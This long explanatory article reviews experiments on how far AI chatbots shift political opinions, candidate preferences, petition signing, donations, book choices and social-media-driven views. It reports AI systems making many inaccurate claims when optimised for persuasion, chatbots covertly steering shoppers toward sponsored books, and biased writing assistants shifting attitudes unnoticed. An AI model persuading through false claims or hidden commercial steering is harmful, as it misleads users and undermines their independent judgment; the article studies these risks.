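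If the company is wrong 30% of the time about who drives, drivers move by 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1 points on average, and everyone else by 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7. The overall average is 7.9, slightly less than if the company sent everybody the same argument. With these numbers, tailoring moves people more than a single argument only if the company guesses right more than 75% of the time.

People's responses to messages may differ more on some issues than on others. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues that matched messages to people. Opinions on a universal basic income moved whether or not the messages were matched, but an attitude related to immigration clearly shifted only when they were matched.

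Researchers also disagree about which facts belong in a profile. Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected their null result, because GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages and demographic facts are cruder than psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the tailoring may have been too weak, but pointed out that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and are the facts campaigns can actually get. Both sides may be right, since psychological profiles could work better and still be out of reach for most campaigns, though perhaps not for a company that holds years of someone's conversations.

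A person's own reasons for a view may be more useful for tailoring than either kind of profile. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, Velez, Liu and Clifford used a language model to ask people about an issue they cared about and identify the belief they described as central to their view. The model then wrote a factual argument against either that belief or another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect lasted at least a week. But arguments against the central belief changed people's overall attitudes more, and for longer. In Ben's case, doubts about the soil would matter more than doubts about the price of seeds. The experiment compared these arguments only with arguments against beliefs people hadn't brought up, so it doesn't show that such tailoring beats the best generic argument.

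A chatbot can learn a person's reasons by talking to them, which may be why a stored profile adds so little to a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found more attitude change in conversations where the chatbot asked personal questions or tailored its messages, though these are only correlations. Calls to action had a much stronger association with attitude change, perhaps because chatbots urge people to act after they have already been persuaded.

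Experiments that compare conversations with fixed messages don't isolate the effect of adapting to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. A conversation usually takes longer and gives the model room for more arguments, so any advantage could come from the extra material.

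### Assistants that remember

Most of these experiments involved a single session with a model that had just received a few facts about the person. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no information about them for the third. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups.

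After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take the chatbots' advice. Memory can't explain this in the memory group, because there were no earlier conversations to remember. But the chatbot had instructions on how to personalise, and these may have made its advice less welcome. Willingness rose in every group over the following days, and the questionnaire group closed roughly half the gap.

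Memory may also lead people to disclose more, which gives a chatbot more information for tailoring its messages. People in the study revealed more about themselves each day, and the number of disclosures grew faster in the group whose chatbot remembered them, although the difference in the overall average narrowly missed statistical significance. But the chatbots gave advice and didn't argue for a position, so we can't tell from the study whether memory makes an assistant more persuasive.

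In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* by Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o tailored its case for transgender rights to people's moral values. This raised support by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, though much of the gain had faded a week later. The comparison group had no conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of the arguments. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues let participants transfer preferences from the AI they already used, but it tested hidden persuasion rather than the effect of knowing the user.

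None of these experiments gave an assistant a position to argue for and months of someone's real conversations, then compared it with an equally persuasive assistant without that history. The history might reveal which belief a person's view depends on, which sources she trusts and when she is too tired to argue. An assistant that used it might also unsettle her by bringing up something she had forgotten telling it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a half-point gain from tailoring to a starting opinion, a short explanation and a few personal facts, so their result is weak evidence about an assistant with a year of its user's conversations.

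## How far a conversation with an AI shifts political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues found that political conversations with an AI shifted views by 8.5 points when the AI had no profile of the listener, and that adding a profile increased the shift by less than half a point. Most of the effect must therefore come from something other than the profile, and their main aim was to identify it. Most of the other large experiments use a similar method.

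A participant rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanges messages with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. A randomly chosen control group has no persuasive conversation. Suppose average support for a car park rises from 50 to 60 among people who talked to the model and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The effect of the conversation is then 9 points, because people would have moved by about one point anyway, perhaps after thinking more about the question.

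Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they completed seven on average, which took about nine minutes.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among commercial models. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which were probably much larger.

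The March version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from the previous August. The two were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves after its initial training. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that using a hundred times as much computing power would add 3.2 points.

The researchers also post-trained models themselves, which increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The gains came from the reward model described earlier, which picks the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies. It added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar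 for the choice to matter much. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

A model's instructions also affected how far it shifted opinions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted views by 8.3 points. Those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, 27% more and the largest shift among the eight strategies tested. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the basic instruction, and so was "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

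Because of these results, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.76, but the data are compatible with values from 0.05 to 0.99. Since the researchers assigned the strategies at random, we know that the instructions caused the difference in persuasion. We can't be as sure that the claims did, because an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or the arguments it chooses.

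The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. An AI with access to web search rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated this way fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

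The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is weak evidence, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The models trained to imitate earlier conversations also became 4.9 points more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

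The researchers estimated how far a system built for maximum persuasion could shift opinions by selecting the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. These conversations shifted views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. The company in the neighbours' story could therefore end up misleading Ben simply by choosing whichever version of its assistant persuaded the most people.

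### Three elections

Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how far conversations with an AI moved opinions about candidates before three national elections. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they had 2,306 people place themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump) and then talk with a model that favoured one of the two. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements. This comparison is rough because the figure for advertisements comes from earlier experiments with other participants.

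In these election experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people whose models argued for opposing candidates, without a control group. In the United States, the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart, and the gap was about twice as large after conversations about policy as after conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. When the models had the standard instructions, the gap was 10.0 points in Canada (766 people), where they argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. If the two sides were equally effective, each moved people about five points in Canada and Poland, less than the 8.5 points for policies in Britain. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm views of Trump and Harris.

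Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. This answer is closer to a preference than a rating is, because it puts one candidate above the others. The share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among participants who talked with the model that supported her, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the model that supported him. In Canada, the corresponding gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

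In the Canadian and Polish experiments, Lin and colleagues tested directly whether facts matter by telling some of the models not to use facts or evidence. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le, who compared commercial models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general. The test still supports the idea that facts account for much of the persuasion, and it doesn't depend on counting claims.

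In the American experiment, an AI fact-checker gave the model's first message an average accuracy score of roughly 88 out of 100 when the model supported Harris and 53 when it supported Trump. By the fourth message, the averages were about 92 and 83. Twelve other models showed a similar imbalance when Lin and colleagues had them write opening messages. A panel of Democrats and Republicans on average agreed with the AI fact-checker's verdicts on all 80 statements they were shown. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the inaccuracies appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

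### Against human persuaders

A shift of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with four kinds of human persuader on ten British policy issues. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

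The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The researchers found the best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and offered them up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

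| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in views (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models were more persuasive than people on all ten issues. The most persuasive person, a debater, shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the AI average in the same studies. Among participants who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

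Some features of the study's design may have favoured the models. Everyone had to type, the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, and the participants were strangers to them. A canvasser may be more persuasive face to face, and people might listen to a friend because they have known them for years. The results do show that a campaign texting strangers could expect these models to be more persuasive than the professionals it might otherwise hire.

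### Why the slowed-down AI only tied

After the first study, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had persuaded people, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their messages became 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

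The AI normally replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

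The researchers randomly assigned people to the slowed-down version, so we can be fairly confident that length and speed caused the AI's advantage. Without that advantage, the models' choice of words, patience and knowledge were not enough to beat the debaters. People talked with the slower AI for as many turns as before, so shorter conversations can't explain why it lost its advantage.

It is less certain why length and speed matter. Hackenburg and colleagues favour an explanation based on the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 6 or 7 points lower for making them feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of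 claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness.

But the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and did just as well as the slower AI, which made twelve. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have done better even at human speed. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or used something that a count of claims doesn't capture.

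A large number of claims could also persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for manipulation because an argument that bears on someone's own concerns gives her a reason to change her mind, whereas the length of a list is a poor guide to the truth. Long, instant replies might also leave people less time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues expected opinions formed with so little scrutiny to fade faster than those formed in conversation with a person, but found no sign that they did.

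Participants were poor at noticing errors. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so participants' protection from false claims depended mainly on which model they talked to.

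### Differences between models

Chen, Kalla and Le tested whether the advice to use facts works for every model. They ran two experiments in 2025 with 19,145 Americans, on raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees for state residents. They mainly measured what percentage of people took the side the chatbot argued for.

In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chatbots arguing against the minimum wage increase had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault blanked out the video on that issue, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. The videos lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the difference may come from the extra time and material.

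In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error overlap, but Anthropic's model also ranked first on each issue in the first experiment, and xAI's ranked last or close to last. These percentages can't be compared directly with points on a 100-point scale, because someone who moves from slightly against to slightly in favour counts as a full shift in the percentages but may have moved only a few points on the scale.

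The instruction to concentrate on information, copied from the 2025 experiments in Britain, made no difference overall. The persuasive effect rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 17.4 to 20.3 points) and Grok 4 (from 10.4 to 13.7), but fell for GPT-5 (from 20.4 to 11.0). Conversations in which the chatbot made more use of sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which it rebutted or challenged the participant were less persuasive, although this may be because chatbots argue more with people who are already resisting.

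These results conflict with the British ones less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation, rather than counting its claims. A model can make thirty claims without naming a source, or dwell on a single statistic. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without being asked, in which case telling them to use more evidence could make them sound stiffer without making them more informative. But the experiments do show that this instruction doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave it to every model in their contests with people, so some models might have won by more with a different one.

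### How long the effects last

People may vote weeks or months after a conversation, so it matters how much of the change lasts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Lin and colleagues reported a similar figure for the American election, where people kept about a third of the change they showed right after the conversation more than a month later. This estimate tracks each person's own change and doesn't compare people who heard opposite sides. When the researchers made that comparison, about 26% of the gap in candidate preference remained, but this was too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people who came back. The comparison is the safer test because it relies on random assignment, so the evidence for a lasting change in opinions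 of the candidates is weaker than "a third" suggests.

The longest follow-up comes from the contests with human persuaders. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

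The 1.9-point shift that remained suggests that some of the change in opinion was real. Participants in such experiments may say what they think the researchers want to hear, but they would have little reason to keep this up for most of a year. None of these studies repeated the persuasion week after week, so we can't tell whether further conversations would maintain the effect or add to it. The neighbours talk to their assistant for a month and then vote, so even a change that fades by the summer could decide what happens to the plot.

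### Beliefs about means, or changed wants?

A model that persuades by supplying facts seems more likely to change people's beliefs than to change what they want for its own sake. If so, most of these participants resemble Ben, who changed his mind about the soil, rather than Carla, who came to care more about parking. The large drop in persuasion when Lin and colleagues barred the model from using facts supports this, as does the participants' sense that they had learned something.

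In a smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues, about 500 people talked with a model about a 2024 Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The researchers then asked them about related issues that the proposal did not cover. For people without extreme views, the table shows the difference between those the model urged to vote yes and those it urged to vote no. For strong opponents, it shows the difference between those urged to vote yes and a control group. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

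| Question | People without extreme views (points) | Strong opponents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot proposal | 22.7 | 14.8 |
| Legalising psychedelics | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| Legalising drugs in general | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | 5.3 | 3.1* |
| Legalising cannabis | 2.6* | −1.3* |

Participants did not become noticeably more willing to legalise cannabis, though they should have if the conversations had made them value personal freedom more. This suggests that they mostly learned, or thought they learned, something about psychedelics. But a change in values is also possible, since many people may have made up their minds about cannabis long ago. The shift on drugs in general could mean that some participants did come to care more about freedom, or only that they were thinking of psychedelics when they answered.

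We can learn even less from the other experiments, because an attitude to a policy combines beliefs and values in a single number. In the earlier example of the exhaust tax, the voter might come to doubt that the tax would work, or she might come to care less about clean air. A researcher who recorded only her opinion of the tax would see the same change in both cases.

Facts may also change a person's priorities. An assistant that gives Carla thirty accurate facts about parking may teach her little that matters to her decision, but after half an hour on the subject, she may give parking more weight than she did before. Participants' opinions may have drifted back because they forgot the facts or because a temporary change in their priorities wore off, so the fading doesn't show whether the conversation changed their beliefs or their priorities.

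An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking people, before and after the conversation, how likely they think each outcome is and how much they care about it. Researchers could also correct the assistant's claim afterwards. If they showed Ben a soil test proving the assistant wrong and he went back to preferring the garden, they could conclude that his preference for the car park had rested on his belief in that claim. If he still wanted the car park, the result would be harder to interpret, because people sometimes go on relying on a claim after learning that it is false.

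## Whether AI changes desires, values and conduct as well as opinions

We know from the story that Carla came to care more about parking, but Ana would have to infer it from what Carla says and does. She could look for three signs. First, Carla should still care about parking in the summer, long after the conversations have ended. Second, a new desire should affect choices that the assistant never mentioned, such as whether Carla turns down a flat she likes because it has no garage. Third, the desire should survive the correction of false beliefs. If Carla's choice instead rests on a false belief, as Ben's may, correcting it should lead her to choose the garden again.

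No single sign is enough, because a belief could produce any one of them. False beliefs can last for years, a general belief can affect many different choices, and people don't always accept corrections. But beliefs alone are unlikely to explain all three signs in the same person. The test is also strict, because it excludes real but brief desires, such as a craving for ice cream that may be gone within the hour. A study that fails the test may still have produced a brief desire, but not the lasting change that people fear.

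The kind of preference that changes also matters. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. They also cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. By steering someone's choice, an AI might therefore also give them a new preference.

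### Signing and giving

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models promoted causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and better treatment of pigs in conversations lasting about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

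The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. In the first experiment, the effect extended beyond signing, but only to gifts to the same campaign. Participants gave 4.9 points more of a cash bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity.

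The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With so few data points, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The strategies also differed little in the signatures they produced (from 16.2 to 23.7 points), which left little variation to explain.

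Telling a model to supply facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes, as in the earlier experiments on opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signing. The effect on signing was larger when the model helped people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) or could mix all the strategies (23.7 points).

The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This suggests the AI mostly got people to act on something they already wanted. In a town where few people vote, a company could win approval for a car park by getting its supporters to the polls, without changing what anyone wants. The researchers did not contact participants again, so we don't know whether any became more active in the cause.

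In the last of their contests between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6. Others talked with one of 18 canvassers, who had to type, as in the other contests. The canvassers came from the same fundraising firm as before, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts rather than additional donors.

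About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the AI's lead shrank from 14.7 points to 1.4 (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +5.0). If the conversation had made people care more about children in need, some of the effect should probably have remained, although people who had already given may have felt they had done their share. The first donation can also be explained without a new desire. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so people who had always cared about children may have come to believe that their money would help.

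### Choosing and buying

It should be easier to create a desire in shoppers, since they often have only a vague idea of what they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked with one of five AI models. They could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. After that, the researchers told them about the experiment, showed which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

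| How the system promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | about −5 points |

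The labels made no clear difference to what people chose, but this comparison is less secure than the others because the researchers tested the labels a few weeks later with new participants. When the chatbot tried to persuade without labels or concealment, only 22.3% of people said they noticed any bias. The models rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books and either added caveats to the others or described them briefly and flatly. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the model treated the alternatives this way.

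Between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept their book at first, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because people would readily have given up books they didn't want. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, although the catalogue's books cost $7.40 on average. Few participants seem to have felt strongly about any of the books, whether or not a chatbot had recommended them.

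The debriefing is one of the few attempts in this research to see whether people stick with a choice after a correction. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds afterward. But the correction was incomplete, because nobody told participants what the chatbot had left out about the other books. They also couldn't swap their book for a different one, so someone who now wished she had picked another novel would still have kept hers if she preferred it to a dollar.

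Shoppers may be able to get some of the missing information by asking for it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested models whose operators had nudged them towards sponsored products. A short user prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The experiment had no human shoppers, so we don't know whether people would think to ask, or would choose differently if they did.

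Some evidence comes from ordinary use of chatbots. With users' permission, Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, matched their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. When a chatbot recommended a brand that a user had shown no recent interest in, 7.2% of users searched for it within a week, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier weeks. Visits to pages selling the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for competing brands that the chatbot hadn't named rose much less, which makes it less likely that users were just in the mood to shop.

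Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that measures such effects. They could not see purchases, and without random assignment they can't rule out that some users already had that brand in mind. Even if the recommendations caused the searches, someone who asks a chatbot which running watch to buy already wants a watch. Learning that a particular brand exists gives her a new derived preference but doesn't change her reasons for wanting a watch.

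*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) recorded purchases in a randomised experiment with 282 users of a travel-planning service. People bought more subscriptions when the company had told its chatbot to sound either enthusiastic or expressionless than when it gave no instruction about tone. With so few users and the same result from opposite tones, it is hard to say what made people buy.

### Moral views and feelings about opponents

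There is less evidence about values. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI changed people's moral stance, but a moral stance, like an attitude to a policy, depends on beliefs as well as values. Someone who dislikes cruelty may turn against eating pork after learning how some farmers keep pigs, without any change in values.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, measured feelings as well as opinions. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans gave their view of aid to Ukraine on a seven-point scale, from stopping all support to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win. Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. Participants then talked for up to six minutes with a version of GPT-4o. It argued for the midpoint with half of them, and discussed the war with the others while trying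 not to change their opinions.

Most people did not change their answer, but enough did to narrow the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative by 15%. The gap did not change in the control group. The effect was still detectable a month later, when Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again under a different researcher's name so that they wouldn't connect the two surveys.

The shift in opinion persisted for a month, but the conversation had little effect on how people felt about those who disagreed with them. Participants did not like their opponents any better or think they shared more moral values with them, although they said they understood them better.

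In the second experiment, on immigration, about 840 people talked with the AI, talked with a person who could earn a dollar for persuading them, or read a list of the same arguments. Opinions moved towards the middle in all three groups, and no method was clearly better than another. Some of this movement may have been chance, because Walter had again left out people at the midpoint, extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, and the experiment had no comparison group without persuasion.

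Participants in this experiment could also share a dollar with someone who had started on the other side of the immigration policy issue. None of the three methods had a clear effect on how much they gave, even though people who talked with the AI said that their opponents' morals were more like their own than they had thought.

### Influence without an argument

An AI can also influence people while helping them with something else. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant suggested text favouring one side were twice as likely to agree with that side in their paragraph as people who wrote without help. They were also more likely to hold that opinion when asked later.

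*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases favouring the tests. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that their attitudes were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

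The second experiment covered four subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, compared with the opinions they had given weeks earlier. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced.

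Williams-Ceci suggests several explanations, which differ in what they imply about desires. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or they may have treated their own essay as evidence of what they thought. Either process could change how much someone cares about an issue without teaching her anything new about it, as happened to Carla. Or the assistant's points may simply have been fresh in people's minds, in which case the effect should fade within days. The researchers took no later measurements that could distinguish between these explanations.

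The failed warnings told people only that the assistant was biased, not what arguments it had left out, so their failure doesn't show that a desire survived correction. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they would not have learned what was missing from a warning that it was biased.

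The short AI summaries that search engines put among their results can have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages, and those who saw a summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, policy support and stated intentions. Putting the summary at the top of the page increased the effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support. The experiment doesn't show whether people acted on their intentions.

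### Changing what the feed ranks highest

Experiments on social media feeds last much longer than a conversation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to use one of two randomly assigned feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. The platform's algorithm chose the posts in one feed, and the other showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed. A total of 4,965 people completed the experiment.

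People who switched from the simple feed to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They gave more priority (by 0.11 standard deviations) to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalty and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) did not change.

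The result on priorities is unusually relevant to desires, because participants ranked policy areas against one another. But the algorithm showed them more posts by conservative activists and far fewer from news outlets. They may have moved crime up the list because they now believed there was more of it, not because they cared more about a given amount of it.

People who started with the algorithm and switched to the simple feed did not move in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's effects persist, and they offer a plausible mechanism. Users who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, whose posts would continue to appear in a simple feed. But this evidence is indirect, because the people who switched to the simple feed were a different group from those whose views the researchers had seen change, and had originally chosen a different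 feed. Nobody surveyed the newly conservative users again after the algorithm was off. If their views do last, a steady supply of similar posts might be maintaining them.

Researchers have also tried to make feeds less divisive. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The five versions tested gave more prominence to constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

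This may be a real, though tiny, change in feeling, because warmth towards a party is not a belief about a matter of fact. The experiment found no detectable effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension only worked on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which may have weakened the effect. Stray and colleagues note that in earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, removing reshared posts or showing less like-minded content had no effect on polarisation, while Piccardi and colleagues reduced it by 2.1 degrees in ten days on X. In the six-month experiment, the extension was still running at the final survey, so the result doesn't show whether the warmer feelings would last without it.

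### Which studies pass the test

None of these studies passes all three parts of the test. The table shows how far each of the main ones got.

| Study | Persistence | Spread to other choices | Survival of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions | No data | Only to gifts to the same campaign | No data |
| Donations | No effect detected after 4.5 months | No data | No data |
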